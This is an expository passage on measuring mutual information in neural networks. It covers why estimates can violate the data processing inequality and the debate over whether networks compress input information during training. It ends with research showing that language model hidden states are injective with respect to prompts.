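Neurons that differ only in their biases can divide up the inputs differently. Suppose a layer has one neuron, whose output u is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and the bins are 1 wide. Every output falls into the same bin, so the binned value is zero. Suppose the next layer has ten neurons, which output u, u + 0.1, u + 0.2, ..., u + 0.9. The second neuron crosses into the next bin when u reaches 0.9, the third when u reaches 0.8, and so on. Together, the ten neurons' bins show which tenth of the interval u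 lies in, so the binned value rises to log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits, even though the second layer has added no information.

With measurement noise, the estimate can rise even if the next layer only repeats the previous layer's output. Suppose a single neuron's output has a Gaussian distribution across inputs, with the same variance as the noise. The noisy output carries ½ log 2 ≈ 0.35 nats of information about the input. If the next layer repeats the output in 100 neurons and the researcher adds independent noise to each, averaging the 100 noisy values cancels most of the noise, and the estimate rises to ½ log 101 ≈ 2.3 nats. With injected noise, all 100 neurons would receive the same noisy value from the layer before, so the mutual information could not exceed 0.35 nats.

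Width can also make estimates fall with depth and so appear to confirm the inequality. In Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby's plots, deeper layers had lower values. Goldfeld and Polyanskiy note that the inequality implies this ordering for the true mutual information but not for the binned values plotted. The network's hidden layers also narrowed from 10 neurons to 3, which by itself tends to lower the binned value.

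### Sampling error

Injected noise guarantees that the true values are in the correct order, but their estimates can still be in the wrong order. This is most likely when two layers carry almost the same amount of information.

The two-layer example in the section on Monte Carlo sampling had true values of about 0.80 and 0.78 nats. With 1,000 random draws per entropy, each entropy estimate is typically off by about 0.02 nats, which is as large as the difference between the layers. Random error alone would put the two estimates in the wrong order in roughly three runs out of ten. More draws would reduce this risk.

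Bias is harder to detect because it can have the same sign in every run. With only one pass per input, the estimate of h(Z₂|X) leaves out the noise that the second layer inherits from the first. In the earlier example, this omission gives 1.59 nats for layer 2, about twice the value for layer 1. Repeating the measurement with one pass per input would put the layers in the same wrong order almost every time.

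A rise with a different cause can also be mistaken for sampling error. In *Mutual information estimation for graph convolutional neural networks*, Landverk and Riemer-Sørensen (2022) trained an ordinary fully connected network, with three hidden layers of 300, 200 and 100 neurons, to sort 169,343 computer science preprints into 40 subject areas. The estimates for the layers were very close together and slightly in the wrong order, which Landverk and Riemer-Sørensen attributed to uncertainty in the estimation.

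That may be right, but they used Kolchinsky and Tracey's upper bound, which in a deterministic network describes hidden vectors with measurement noise. The inequality does not guarantee the order of such values, even when there is no uncertainty. They also report that larger noise tends to produce apparent violations in fully connected networks. The same happens in the times-100 example. Both layers would give 1.39 nats with noise of 0.001, and the rise appears only once the noise is large enough to hide the differences in layer 1.

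### Measuring part of the network's state

The inequality applies only if Z includes everything that later layers receive. If Z leaves something out, the true mutual information between X and the measured part can rise from one layer to the next, and even a perfect estimator would show the rise.

In a network with residual connections, each block computes a correction and adds it to a running total, which the network passes on:

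Sₗ = Sₗ₋₁ + fₗ(Sₗ₋₁).

Suppose there are eight equally likely inputs, each labelled with three binary digits, and the running total identifies each of them. The correction f₁ might depend only on the first digit and carry 1 bit. The next correction, f₂, can still depend on all three digits, because it is computed from the running total. If f₂ carries all 3 bits, a researcher who measures only the corrections will find a rise from 1 bit to 3. The full running total still obeys the data processing inequality.

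The same can happen in a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. A transformer keeps a separate vector for each token (a word or part of a word), and its attention layers move information between these vectors. Suppose a text has two tokens, each chosen independently from two equally likely words. At the start, the second token's vector carries 1 bit about the text. After an attention layer, it may carry 2 bits, 1 about each token. The vectors for all the tokens together cannot gain information about the text. But measurements on language models often use a single token's vector, so a rise with depth is not necessarily an error.

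Graph convolutional networks process linked items, such as scientific papers that cite one another. Each layer combines a paper's vector with those of its neighbours in the citation graph, multiplies the result by a weight matrix and applies an activation function. Landverk and Riemer-Sørensen trained such a network on Cora, a set of 2,708 papers from seven fields. Their estimates obeyed the inequality when the noise variance was 0.1 but violated it when the variance was lower.

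Landverk and Riemer-Sørensen explain that the inequality need not hold here because every hidden layer uses the citation links again, and these links are part of the input. Whether this is right depends on what Z includes. It is right if Z is the vector of one randomly chosen paper. Two papers might have the same vector after layer 1 but have neighbours with different vectors, so layer 2 can give them different vectors. But if Z includes the vectors of all the papers, and the links are fixed like the weights, each layer depends only on the layer before and the inequality holds.

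### Activation patterns accumulated over layers

A researcher can also make the estimate rise by including information from earlier layers. Each neuron in a ReLU network is either on, with a positive output, or off, with an output of zero. *Intrinsic Information-Theoretic Analysis of ReLU Nets* (2026) records which neurons are on in all the layers up to a given depth. Inputs with the same record belong to the same region of the input space, and within each region the network computes a linear function plus a constant.

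Going one layer deeper adds entries to the record and never removes any. A region can therefore split but can't merge with another. If Πₗ is the record up to layer l, then Πₗ can be read off from Πₗ₊₁ by ignoring the last entries, so the data processing inequality applies in the opposite direction:

I(X;Πₗ) ≤ I(X;Πₗ₊₁).

A small example shows both directions. The inputs 1, 2, 3 and 4 are equally likely and pass through three layers with one ReLU neuron each. The first neuron leaves its input unchanged. The second subtracts 2.5 and the third subtracts 1, each before applying the ReLU.

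| Layer | Outputs for 1, 2, 3 and 4 | I(X;Zₗ) | I(X;Πₗ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 2 bits | 0 bits |
| 2 | 0, 0, 0.5, 1.5 | 1.5 bits | 1 bit |
| 3 | 0, 0, 0, 0.5 | 0.81 bits | 1.5 bits |

The output loses information at each step, while the accumulated record gains it. In layer 3, inputs 1, 2 and 3 all give an output of zero, but the record still distinguishes 3 from the other two because the second neuron was on for 3 and off for 1 and 2.

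The ReLU paper measured information about the label, I(Y;Πₗ), which for the same reason can't fall with depth. It used 75 networks and three datasets: artificial two-dimensional points, data on breast tumours, and MNIST images reduced to ten numbers each. The average estimate rose with depth on all three. On MNIST it rose from about 0.95 bits in the first layer to 2.0 bits in the third, out of a possible 3.32.

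The paper also estimated label information from the hidden vectors, and the trend depended on the estimator. On MNIST, the nearest-neighbour estimator KSG gave between 2.7 and 2.8 bits in all three layers. On the artificial points, its estimate fell from about 2.6 bits to 2.4. But the estimates from binning, with eight bins per neuron, and from clustering the hidden vectors both rose with depth, much like the estimate from the accumulated record. A rise is mathematically expected for the record, but for the hidden vectors it must be an estimation error, because the true I(Zₗ;Y) can't increase from layer to layer.

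A rise in the record's label information is also weak evidence that the deeper layers have learned about the classes. More neurons produce more regions, and small regions tend to contain inputs of a single class. The paper tested this by training networks on randomly shuffled labels. On the artificial points, a network with three layers of 25 neurons classified only 15.9% of the test points correctly, but the estimate of its record's information about the true labels was still 2.43 bits, out of a possible 2.64.

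### What a violation proves

If Z is the complete output of each layer in a feedforward network, a rise in Î(X;Z) from one layer to the next proves that at least one of the two estimates is wrong. It does not show which one, or whether the cause is measurement noise, width or sampling.

A rise can be more informative if each value is known to be a lower bound on the true mutual information. This is the case for noisy or binned copies when sampling error is negligible, since copying a layer with noise or rounding can't add information about the input. For the noisy copies in the times-100 example,

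I(X;M₂) ≤ I(X;Z₂) ≤ I(X;Z₁).

Since layer 2 has a value of 1.39 nats, layer 1 must also have carried at least 1.39 nats, and the measurement of layer 1 missed almost all of it. One can replace each layer's lower bound with the highest lower bound found in that layer or any later one. This gives tighter bounds, which can't rise with depth. The correction is valid only for true lower bounds on complete layers. Applied to ordinary estimates, it would carry an overestimate in a late layer back to every earlier one.

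Measures of how much information a limited decoder can extract may legitimately rise from one layer to the next, because a layer can make information easier to read without adding any. The data processing inequality does not restrict such measures.

### Why obeying the inequality proves little

Wickstrøm and colleagues treat agreement with the inequality as a sign of a good estimator. Their kernel-based estimate fell, on average, from each layer to the next in a fully connected network trained on MNIST, and at all but one of the steps in VGG16, trained on CIFAR-10.

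This is weaker support than it may seem, because the kernel-based measure is not I(X;Z) and its kernel width differs between layers, so the inequality does not guarantee that the measure won't rise from one layer to the next. Good agreement with the inequality therefore doesn't show that the measure tracks the mutual information, nor would a single violation refute the measure. The differences between the early layers were also much smaller than those between later ones, and averages can hide occasional violations.

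An estimator can obey the inequality and still be useless, for example if it returns zero for every layer, or log N for every layer. Binned estimates for wide layers come close to the log N case. In the MNIST network that Goldfeld and colleagues studied, the binned estimates were so close to log N that they could hardly rise from one layer to the next.

Agreement with the inequality is even weaker evidence if researchers used it to choose the settings. Landverk and Riemer-Sørensen tried several noise levels and selected ones at which the fully connected network did not strongly violate the inequality. That is a reasonable way to discard bad settings, but the resulting order isn't independent evidence that the estimates are right. Several noise levels might pass this test and still give very different estimates.

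### Remedies

Injecting noise into every layer removes the mismatch between the measured values and the values that later layers receive. The noise must be present during training so that the network can learn to keep important signals further apart than the noise. Adding noise of 1 to the finished times-100 network would destroy nearly all its information in the first layer. Goldfeld and colleagues injected noise of 0.005 while training a network on the task with 4,096 inputs, and the network reached 97% test accuracy. Estimates for such a network still need enough samples and enough passes per input. If Z covers the whole layer, a rise in the estimate from one layer to the next points to an estimation error.

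Researchers who study an existing deterministic network can't inject noise without changing it. They can instead choose one noise level for all layers and justify it before looking at the results. They could, for example, base it on the precision at which the network will run. For networks with injected noise, Goldfeld and colleagues recommend the level that gives the best performance on held-out data, provided that estimation is feasible at that level.

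The estimate can still rise when the level of measurement noise is fixed, but the rise is easier to interpret. In the times-100 example, it reflects a real increase in the distances between hidden vectors. Noise of 1 hides some differences in the first layer, but the same differences are large enough to detect in the second. Repeating the measurement at several noise levels shows how much the ranking of the layers depends on the level chosen.

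Adapting the measurement to each layer removes the effect of simple rescaling. *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) resets the bin boundaries for each layer and each epoch so that every bin contains the same number of distinct activation values. With two such bins, the estimate is 1 bit for both layers of the times-100 example.

But the binned layers still don't form a Markov chain when the bins are adaptive. Suppose the second layer instead has two neurons, one that repeats the first layer's output and another that adds 0.2 to it. The layer has six distinct values, from 0 to 0.5, and the boundary between the two bins lies between 0.2 and 0.3. The first neuron separates the fourth input from the others, and the second neuron separates the first. The binned estimate rises from 1 bit to 1.5, although the second layer contains no new information about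 the input.

Comparing the trained network with one that has the same layers but random weights can show whether a rise depends on learning. If a wide layer in the random network also has a higher estimate than the narrow layer before it, the architecture alone is enough to produce the rise. Starting estimates can differ greatly between kinds of network. In the binary networks described above, the estimates were highest in the first epoch because random weights produce varied patterns of zeros and ones. In networks with real-valued outputs, small initial weights produce small outputs that occupy only a few bins, so binned estimates start low.

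For the same reason, an untrained network may be a poor match for a trained one whose weights have grown. Shuffling the trained weights within each layer gives a closer comparison because it keeps their sizes but removes their learned arrangement. A rise that disappears after shuffling depends on that arrangement. In a feedforward network, such a rise may show that training has moved the hidden vectors further apart, but it can't be a gain in information about the input.

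## Do networks lose information about their inputs as they train?

Some networks lose information about their inputs as they train, but many don't, and a network can classify new inputs well without losing information. The debate began with an experiment that Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby published in 2017. In a deterministic network like theirs, the true I(X;Z) stays infinite or constant during training, so a fall in the estimate usually means that the hidden vectors have moved closer together. In networks with built-in noise or rounding, the true value can fall, and has in some experiments.

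### The information plane and the 2017 experiment

The information plane is a graph with Î(X;Z) on the horizontal axis and Î(Z;Y) on the vertical axis. Each layer is a point on this graph that moves as training changes the weights. A layer moves up when its output becomes more informative about the label, which researchers call fitting. It moves left when Î(X;Z) falls, which they call compression. If training gradually turned layer 1 of the eight-input network into layer 3, its point would move left from 3 bits to 1, while its height stayed at 1 bit.

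Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby used inputs of 12 binary digits, which represented 12 points on a sphere. Rotating the sphere did not change the label. Their network had hidden layers of 10, 7, 5, 4 and 3 tanh neurons and two output neurons. They trained it by stochastic gradient descent, which updates the weights after each small random batch of examples, and added no penalty to simplify the hidden layers. They repeated the training 50 times, each with new random starting weights and a new random training sample, usually 85% of the 4,096 possible inputs. To estimate the mutual information, they sorted each neuron's output into 30 bins and counted the binned outputs over all 4,096 inputs.

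In the first few hundred epochs, Î(Z;Y) rose. Then, over thousands of epochs, Î(X;Z) slowly fell. The 50 networks took similar paths and ended close together. Training on a second artificial task showed the same pattern.

Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby attributed the fall to the randomness of the training method. For about the first 350 epochs, the average gradient was much larger than its variation between batches, so the weights moved steadily in one direction. After that, the variation dominated, and the weights wandered almost at random. They argued that this wandering reduces each layer's information about the input as far as the training error allows. They believed this compression was "largely responsible for the absence of overfitting" in deep learning.

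When they trained on only 5% of the patterns, the layers lost information about the label as well as the input during the compression phase, which complicates this claim. They expected their findings to extend to larger networks, but on MNIST they checked only the gradients and did not estimate mutual information.

### Tanh and ReLU

Saxe, Bansal and colleagues repeated the experiment with the original code and again found compression (*On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, 2019, updated from a 2018 paper). When they replaced tanh with ReLU in the hidden layers and used 100 bins between the smallest and largest outputs, Î(X;Z) rose throughout training in every ReLU layer. They found the same contrast between tanh and ReLU in larger networks trained on MNIST, where they estimated mutual information with measurement noise instead of bins.

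To explain the difference, Saxe and colleagues analysed one hidden neuron that multiplies a Gaussian input by a weight w and then applies its activation function. The table shows the binned mutual information when the input has standard deviation 1 and the bins are as wide as those in the 2017 experiment.

| Weight w | Tanh neuron | ReLU neuron |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.6 bits | 1.1 bits |
| 1 | 4.9 bits | 3.3 bits |
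| 10 | 2.0 bits | 5.1 bits |
| 100 | 1.2 bits | 6.8 bits |

When the weight is small, the tanh outputs occupy only a few bins around zero. A weight of 1 spreads them almost evenly over all 30 bins. With a large weight, nearly every output falls into one of the two end bins, near −1 or 1, so the mutual information estimate approaches 1 bit. A ReLU neuron outputs zero for half the inputs but spreads the other half over more bins as the weight grows. Training usually starts with small weights and enlarges them, so the estimate rises and then falls for tanh but only rises for ReLU. The tanh neuron never loses information, because its output determines the input exactly at every nonzero weight.

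Lorenzen and colleagues recount that while Saxe and colleagues' paper was under review, Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby posted a reply entitled "Data falsifying the claims of this ICLR submission all together". The two said that Saxe and colleagues did not know how to estimate mutual information, and presented a ReLU network that showed both phases. Saxe and colleagues tried two other estimators and still found no compression in their ReLU networks.

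*Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks* offers a partial explanation for the disagreement. Saxe and colleagues used the same bins for every layer and epoch, with a range wide enough to include the largest output at any point in training. But the largest outputs of different layers and epochs can differ by a factor of 100, so most of a layer's outputs may fall into the lowest bin. When the bins or noise were adapted to each layer and epoch, the estimates showed compression in some ReLU networks.

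The result depended on the random starting weights. One ReLU network compressed first and fitted later, another only fitted, and a third barely moved in the information plane. Averaged over 50 starts, the ReLU networks showed neither clear fitting nor clear compression. Networks with ELU or Swish, two other activation functions with no upper limit, did compress on average. L2 regularisation, which penalises large weights, also caused strong compression in ReLU networks. Î(X;Z) can therefore fall without a bounded activation function, although the adaptive estimates still describe how the hidden vectors are arranged, not a loss of information in a deterministic network.

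### Is random training the cause?

Saxe and colleagues also trained networks by full-batch gradient descent, which calculates every update from the whole training set, so the choice of batches adds no randomness. The tanh networks compressed much as before, and the ReLU networks still did not. The gradients changed from steady to fluctuating in both kinds of network, so this change alone can't cause compression.

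The theoretical argument also has a gap. Random wandering of the weights during training may produce very different weights in different runs. But this does not imply that any one network has an uninformative hidden layer, because I(X;Z) concerns the uncertainty about the input in a single network with fixed weights.

Another test used linear networks, whose neurons apply no nonlinear function. With Gaussian inputs and Gaussian measurement noise, the mutual information in these networks can be calculated exactly rather than estimated. The mutual information did not fall during training, either in a network that generalised well or in one that overfitted badly. It did fall in a tanh network that overfitted after being trained on 30% of the patterns from the 2017 task.

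These results seem to conflict with the idea that a good classifier ignores irrelevant details. Saxe and colleagues therefore trained a linear network on 100 inputs, of which only 30 affected the correct answer. The hidden layer's information about the other 70 rose at first and then fell, while its information about all 100 showed no compression phase. The network was discarding irrelevant information while it fitted the relevant part, so I(X;Z) can rise even when a network is losing information about some of its inputs.

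### Compression as clustering

Goldfeld and colleagues trained networks with injected noise, in which the true I(X;Z) is finite and can change. One network used tanh neurons and a noise level of 0.005 on the 2017 task. Its fifth layer has only three neurons, so they could plot the layer's outputs in three dimensions and see why I(X;Z) changed. The estimate, Î(X;Z), rose early in training as the hidden vectors spread out. At around epoch 80, the vectors began to cluster, mostly with others from the same class, and the estimate fell. It fell further as the neurons' outputs approached −1 and 1, which pushed the clusters into opposite corners of a cube.

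The noise makes inputs in a tight cluster hard to distinguish, so clustering reduces the information that the layer carries. To test this explanation, Goldfeld and colleagues trained the same network with a penalty that prevents tight clusters. After each ordinary update, they adjusted the weight matrix W again:

W ← W − α(WWᵀ − I)W,

where α is a small positive number and I is the identity matrix. This pushes the weight vectors of the neurons in a layer towards length 1 and makes them nearly perpendicular to one another. Because the weights can't grow large, most outputs stay away from −1 and 1. Apart from small fluctuations early in training, compression disappeared, and test accuracy was 98% instead of 97%.

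The test loss, a measure of error that also takes the network's confidence into account, rose only in the network without the penalty. The rise began at about epoch 3,200, while layers 4 and 5 were compressing. This comparison shows that the network can generalise well without compression. It doesn't show that compression was harmful, because the penalty also changed the weights in other ways.

A linear version of the network, with a noise level of 0.01, also compressed and reached 89% accuracy. Its hidden vectors formed several clusters, and its narrow layers projected them onto fewer dimensions. The linear networks that Saxe and colleagues studied did not compress, perhaps because they had hidden layers of 100 neurons and Gaussian inputs that varied equally in all directions. Goldfeld and colleagues found almost no compression in noisy ReLU networks. Many outputs gathered at zero, but others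 moved further apart along the positive axis, and the two effects roughly cancelled.

They also calculated the binned entropy for each of these networks. Its values differed from Î(X;Z), but it rose and fell at similar times, because hidden vectors occupy fewer bins when they cluster. Clustering also lowers the binned entropy in a deterministic network, even though I(X;Z) can't change there.

For example, suppose a deterministic tanh layer receives the 4,096 inputs of the 2017 task, 2,048 in each class, and maps each class into its own bin. The binned value of the mutual information is 1 bit, but if all the hidden vectors still differ slightly, the true value is 12 bits. Training has reduced only the information that remains after the researcher rounds the hidden values.

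Clustering can also occur when the binned value stays constant. In the MNIST network whose binned entropy stayed near log N, Goldfeld and colleagues measured the distances between hidden vectors directly. After one epoch of training, two images of the same digit were typically much closer together in the last two layers than two images of different digits. Geiger calls this kind of change geometric compression, and includes cases in which all the hidden vectors shrink towards one point. In his review, he concludes that geometric compression can explain many of the falls researchers have found in the information plane.

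### Networks with a finite value

Lorenzen and colleagues trained their 8-bit quantised networks on the 2017 task for 8,000 epochs, 50 times for each activation function. These networks round each neuron's output before passing it on, and the mutual information was calculated exactly. With tanh, the output layer and the last hidden layer compressed, while the earlier hidden layers kept almost all their information throughout. With ReLU, only the output layer clearly compressed. These results support both sides of the dispute, because they show that compression can really occur but doesn't always.

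Lorenzen and colleagues found small compression phases in the ReLU layers of a narrow MNIST network at around epoch 1,500, whereas wider networks retained almost all the information about their inputs. Whether a layer loses information therefore doesn't depend only on its activation function. The layer has to be narrow enough, or its values coarse enough, for different inputs to produce the same output.

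Exact results for other networks also vary. Geiger describes a study of random binary networks on the 2017 task, in which the information about both the input and the label rose throughout training. No compression phase appeared even when the training objective rewarded a small I(X;Z). Gabrié and colleagues studied networks simple enough for a method from statistical physics to calculate their entropies. According to Geiger's review, they found compression in some cases but not others, and argued against a causal link between compression and generalisation.

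Adilova and colleagues measured the mutual information between the input and one hidden layer in each of three classifiers. They used Gaussian dropout in that layer, which also makes the value finite. Two of the classifiers, a small convolutional network and a fully connected network, were trained on MNIST, and the third, ResNet18, was trained on CIFAR-10. Their own estimator showed clear compression in all three, but binning showed none, even with different bin sizes. They suggest that the compression may not involve clustering, or that the binned estimates may have needed more data than was available. Until someone establishes which is right, these results can't count as evidence for the clustering explanation.

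Butakov and colleagues found a less orderly pattern in their convolutional MNIST classifier, after reducing each image and each layer's output to four numbers. The estimates rose and fell several times, the number of fitting and compression phases seemed to differ between layers, and there was no clear large-scale compression at the end of training. The first change from fitting to compression coincided with a faster drop in the training loss, whereas in the 2017 account compression begins once the error is small. But some of these changes might reflect changes in how much information the four numbers captured.

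### 375 binary networks

In *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks* (2026), Maximilian Nothnagel and Bernhard Geiger tested whether binary networks compress and whether compression goes with higher accuracy. They ran 125 experiments three times each, training a total of 375 networks for 3,000 epochs each. They used the task with 4,096 inputs and the image datasets MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10.

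Each neuron in the fully connected hidden layers outputs 0 or 1, while the weights and any convolutional layers use real numbers. A neuron's output is therefore a step function of its input, with a slope of zero almost everywhere, which would normally prevent gradient-based training. Nothnagel and Geiger used a standard workaround, calculating gradients as if each neuron passed its input on unchanged when that input was between −1 and 1, and setting the gradient to zero otherwise.

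The measurements cover only layers of at most ten neurons, which are narrow enough for reliable estimates on the image datasets. On the 4,096-input task, the estimates for layers of eight and ten neurons are less reliable because there are fewer validation samples.

Nothnagel and Geiger criticise earlier studies for ignoring this limit. They note that a layer of eight neurons at 8-bit precision, like those Lorenzen and colleagues studied, has about 10¹⁹ possible outputs, which would require about 10³⁵ samples. This objection is fair if the aim is to learn about all possible handwritten digits, but it does not affect the results on the 2017 task, because Lorenzen and colleagues counted all 4,096 of that task's possible inputs.

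To measure how much a layer had compressed by the end of training, Nothnagel and Geiger defined a compression factor:

compression factor = (highest Î(X;Z) in any epoch − average Î(X;Z) over the last 50 epochs) / highest Î(X;Z) in any epoch.

If the mutual information estimate peaks at 8 bits and averages 6 bits over the last 50 epochs, the compression factor is 25%. All four datasets showed some compression, and the factor was at least 25% in a large majority of experiments. Weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at each update, strengthened compression on the 4,096-input task and CIFAR-10, but its effect was less clear on the other two datasets. In a small network with two measured layers, the later layer tended to compress less.

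A high compression factor does not prove that training has two phases. The factor compares the mutual information estimate at the end of training with its peak, whenever the peak occurs. In the three networks whose paths the paper shows in detail, the estimate peaked in the first epoch. The factor is also positive if the estimate falls early and then partly recovers, as it did in one of these networks.

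The three paths differed considerably:

- In a network trained on MNIST, Î(X;Z) fell sharply within the first hundred epochs and ended just above log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits. Most images had probably collapsed to ten patterns, one for each digit, and accuracy was 96.8%.
- In the small FashionMNIST network described in the previous section, the last hidden layer compressed only temporarily. Accuracy was 83.0%.
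- In a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, Î(X;Z) fell early, before most of the rise in Î(Z;Y). Accuracy was only 53.3%.

To answer the second question, Nothnagel and Geiger compared accuracy with Î(X;Z) at the end of training. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if ranking the networks by retained information gives the same order as ranking them by accuracy, and −1 if it gives the reverse order. If networks that compressed more also generalised better, the correlations would be negative. The table shows the results for the last hidden layer on two of the datasets.

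| Hidden layers | MNIST | FashionMNIST |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024, 20, 20, 20 and 10 neurons | −0.76 | −0.36 |
| LeNet5, a small convolutional network | −0.57 | −0.29 (not significant) |
| 50, 10 and 10 neurons | 0.38 | 0.77 |
| Bottleneck: narrows to 2–10 neurons, then widens to 10 | 0.68 | 0.86 |
| Hourglass: narrows to 2–10 neurons, then widens to 20 before a last layer of 10 | 0.78 | 0.60 |

The sign of the correlation depends more on the architecture than on which of these two datasets the network learned. On CIFAR-10, the correlation was negative for LeNet5 (−0.64) but positive for a variant with different layer widths (0.49). On the 4,096-input task, it was positive in all four layers, at about 0.5 to 0.6. Of the 19 correlations in the paper, 12 are significantly positive, 4 significantly negative and 3 not significant.

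The count of positive results overstates the evidence that compression is harmful. In the bottleneck and hourglass networks, the width of the narrowest layer limits both accuracy and how much information later layers carry about the input. If that layer has two neurons, it can produce only four patterns, so later layers carry at most 2 bits about the input. The network can then predict at most four of the ten classes, which limits its accuracy to about 40%. A wider bottleneck allows higher values of both, which alone could produce a positive correlation.

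Weight decay can also affect both accuracy and Î(X;Z). In the small FashionMNIST network, moderate weight decay raised both and stronger weight decay lowered both, so the two were positively correlated. In the 1,024-neuron network on MNIST, stronger weight decay lowered accuracy but raised Î(X;Z), so the two were negatively correlated. Nothnagel and Geiger call the rise in Î(X;Z) surprising and do not explain it.

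The study's mixed results suggest that when I(X;Z) is low, the layer may have discarded irrelevant details, or it may have lost information that the task requires, as in a network that has failed to learn. The value of I(X;Z) alone doesn't show which has happened. The study covers only small networks and their narrowest layers, so it doesn't show how common each case is in large networks. But its results are enough to refute the general claim that compressed layers generalise better.

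### Does compression cause generalisation?

The 2017 claim was causal, so a correlation could not have proved it either. Geiger reviewed 20 studies of the information plane, including several of those above. Six found compression, five did not, and nine had mixed results. He judged the evidence for a causal link between compression and generalisation less convincing than the evidence against one. Because the studies used different estimators, they often measured different quantities under the same name. A tally of their results therefore means little, and individual counterexamples are more informative.

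A network can generalise well without compression in its hidden layers. Geiger points out that in networks with excellent accuracy, wide and convolutional layers often give every test image a distinct output, even after coarse binning. Stronger evidence comes from networks that are invertible by design, which can also classify well. Their structure guarantees that the input can be reconstructed from the hidden layers, whatever the weights, so those layers lose no information about it.

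A classifier's final decision has to discard information, because a choice among ten classes carries at most 3.3 bits, however detailed the input photograph. An invertible network can delay this loss until the last step, after its hidden layers have arranged the inputs so that the classes are easy to separate.

Compression isn't sufficient either, as the overfitted tanh networks show. A layer that gives the same output for every input has compressed as far as possible, but the network can do no better than guess.

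Compression may still often help, and the best evidence for this concerns the output layer. *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks* compared ReLU networks that differed only in their starting weights, and found that those with more compression in the output layer were more accurate. Compression in the hidden layers did not correlate significantly with accuracy. Geiger cites similar findings for larger networks and gives a plausible explanation. The output layer holds a probability for each class, and as a network becomes more confident, these probabilities move towards 0 or 1 and fall into fewer bins, so compression there may simply be a sign that the network has learned the task.

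The results with L2 regularisation have a similar weakness. The penalty increased compression and prevented overfitting, but these may be separate effects of keeping the weights small. The orthonormality penalty also restricted the weights and was associated with better test results, but it removed compression.

A more direct test is to penalise I(X;Z) and measure the error. Adilova and colleagues did this in a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, using information dropout, whose training loss includes an upper bound on I(X;Z). A heavier penalty lowered the estimate of I(X;Z), but too heavy a penalty raised the test error by 5% and the training error by 10%, so the network had lost information it needed.

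The final value of I(X;Z) also did not indicate whether it had fallen during training. With a heavy penalty, the estimate stayed low from the start and there was almost no compression phase. With a light penalty, the full-sized network compressed clearly, but a version with a quarter as many filters did not. The smaller network's estimate rose throughout training to about the level that the larger network's had fallen to.

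## How much of a text do a language model's hidden states retain?

In theory, a language model's hidden states retain all the information in its input text, because different prompts almost certainly produce different hidden vectors. Researchers have also recovered short prompts exactly from these vectors. Other studies report that language models discard information about their input as they train, but those studies measure that information at a much coarser resolution.

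At each layer, a language model computes one hidden vector for every token position. Most current models are decoder-only transformers, in which the vector at a position depends only on the token there and on earlier tokens. The model predicts the next token from the final layer's vector at the last position.

The studies differ in what they treat as the input X. For the prompt "the cat sat on", X might be the whole prompt, the current token ("on") or a short run of tokens ("sat on"). Each choice gives a different I(X;Z), even for the same hidden vector.

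### Different prompts get different vectors

Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible*, take X to be the whole prompt and Z to be the final layer's vector at the last position. They proved that with probability 1, no two prompts share a vector, under these conditions:

- Every component of the decoder-only transformer is an analytic function. This holds for GELU and tanh but not for ReLU.
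- The starting weights come from a distribution with a probability density, such as a Gaussian.
- The vocabulary and the maximum prompt length are finite.
- Training consists of a finite number of gradient descent steps, with step sizes between 0 and 1.

The vector then identifies the prompt, so H(X|Z) = 0 and I(X;Z) = H(X), both before and after training. The deterministic networks with finite datasets discussed earlier gave the same result.

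The proof treats the squared distance between two different prompts' vectors as a function of the model's weights. Because this function is analytic, it is either zero for all weights or zero only on a set of weights with no volume. One choice of weights that gives the prompts different vectors rules out the first case. If the prompts differ in their last token, the weights can make the final vector depend only on that token and its position. If they differ earlier, one attention head can copy information from the first differing position to the last one.

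There are finitely many pairs of prompts, so the weights that make at least one pair collide also have no volume, and random starting weights almost surely avoid them. A gradient descent step can stretch and bend the space of weights but, outside a set of weights with no volume, it can't flatten a region with volume into one without. The probability of a collision therefore stays at zero after any finite number of steps.

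Someone could still build a model with collisions on purpose, for example by giving two tokens the same embedding (the vector that represents a token at the model's input). Von Strauss (2025), in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, extended the result to the last position's vector in every layer. In each layer, either some pair of prompts collides whatever the weights are, or almost no choice of weights causes a collision. The first case applies before any attention, because the last position's vector then contains no information about earlier tokens.

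### Rounding and near-collisions

The theorem treats weights and hidden vectors as exact real numbers. Von Strauss points out that training in practice uses rounded numbers, and often operations such as clipping, which the proof doesn't cover.

Because of rounding, some different prompts must share the same hidden vector once prompts are long enough. Suppose a hidden vector consists of 2,048 numbers of 16 bits each, so it has at most 2³²⁷⁶⁸ possible values. With a vocabulary of 32,768 tokens, each token adds 15 bits, so there are more possible prompts of 2,185 tokens than possible vectors. But nearly all of these possible prompts are gibberish, and ordinary text has much lower entropy, so I(X;Z) could still be very close to H(X) for the prompts that people write.

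Nikolaou and colleagues searched for collisions among 100,000 prompts from web pages, Wikipedia and computer code. They compared about 5 billion pairs and found none whose vectors were closer than 10⁻⁶, their threshold for a collision, in any model or layer. The table shows the smallest distance between any two prompts' vectors in three of the models.

| Model | First layer | Middle layer | Last layer |
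|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.001 | 0.129 | 0.620 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.002 | 0.187 | 1.274 |
| Phi-4-mini | 0.014 | 1.336 | 9.020 |

They also took the 10 prompts whose vectors were closest together and extended each with every token in the vocabulary. This gave more than 343 billion pairs per model, again without a collision. These searches covered a tiny fraction of all possible prompts, but included pairs especially likely to collide.

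The increase in distance with depth doesn't show that deeper layers separate prompts better. Von Strauss found a similar increase in Llama 3 and Qwen models and attributed it to the growing length of the vectors. After he rescaled each layer by a typical vector length, the distances were roughly the same across layers.

The difference between two vectors can also be too small to be useful in practice. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) computed the hidden vectors of a small model, TinyLlama-1.1B, in two 16-bit number formats. For the same text, the distance between the two versions grew from 0.002 at the first layer to 0.92 at the last. Distances in different models aren't directly comparable, but 0.92 is about as large as the smallest distances between prompts in the table. Someone matching vectors across number formats could therefore confuse the closest prompts, even though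 no two of them share a vector within one format.

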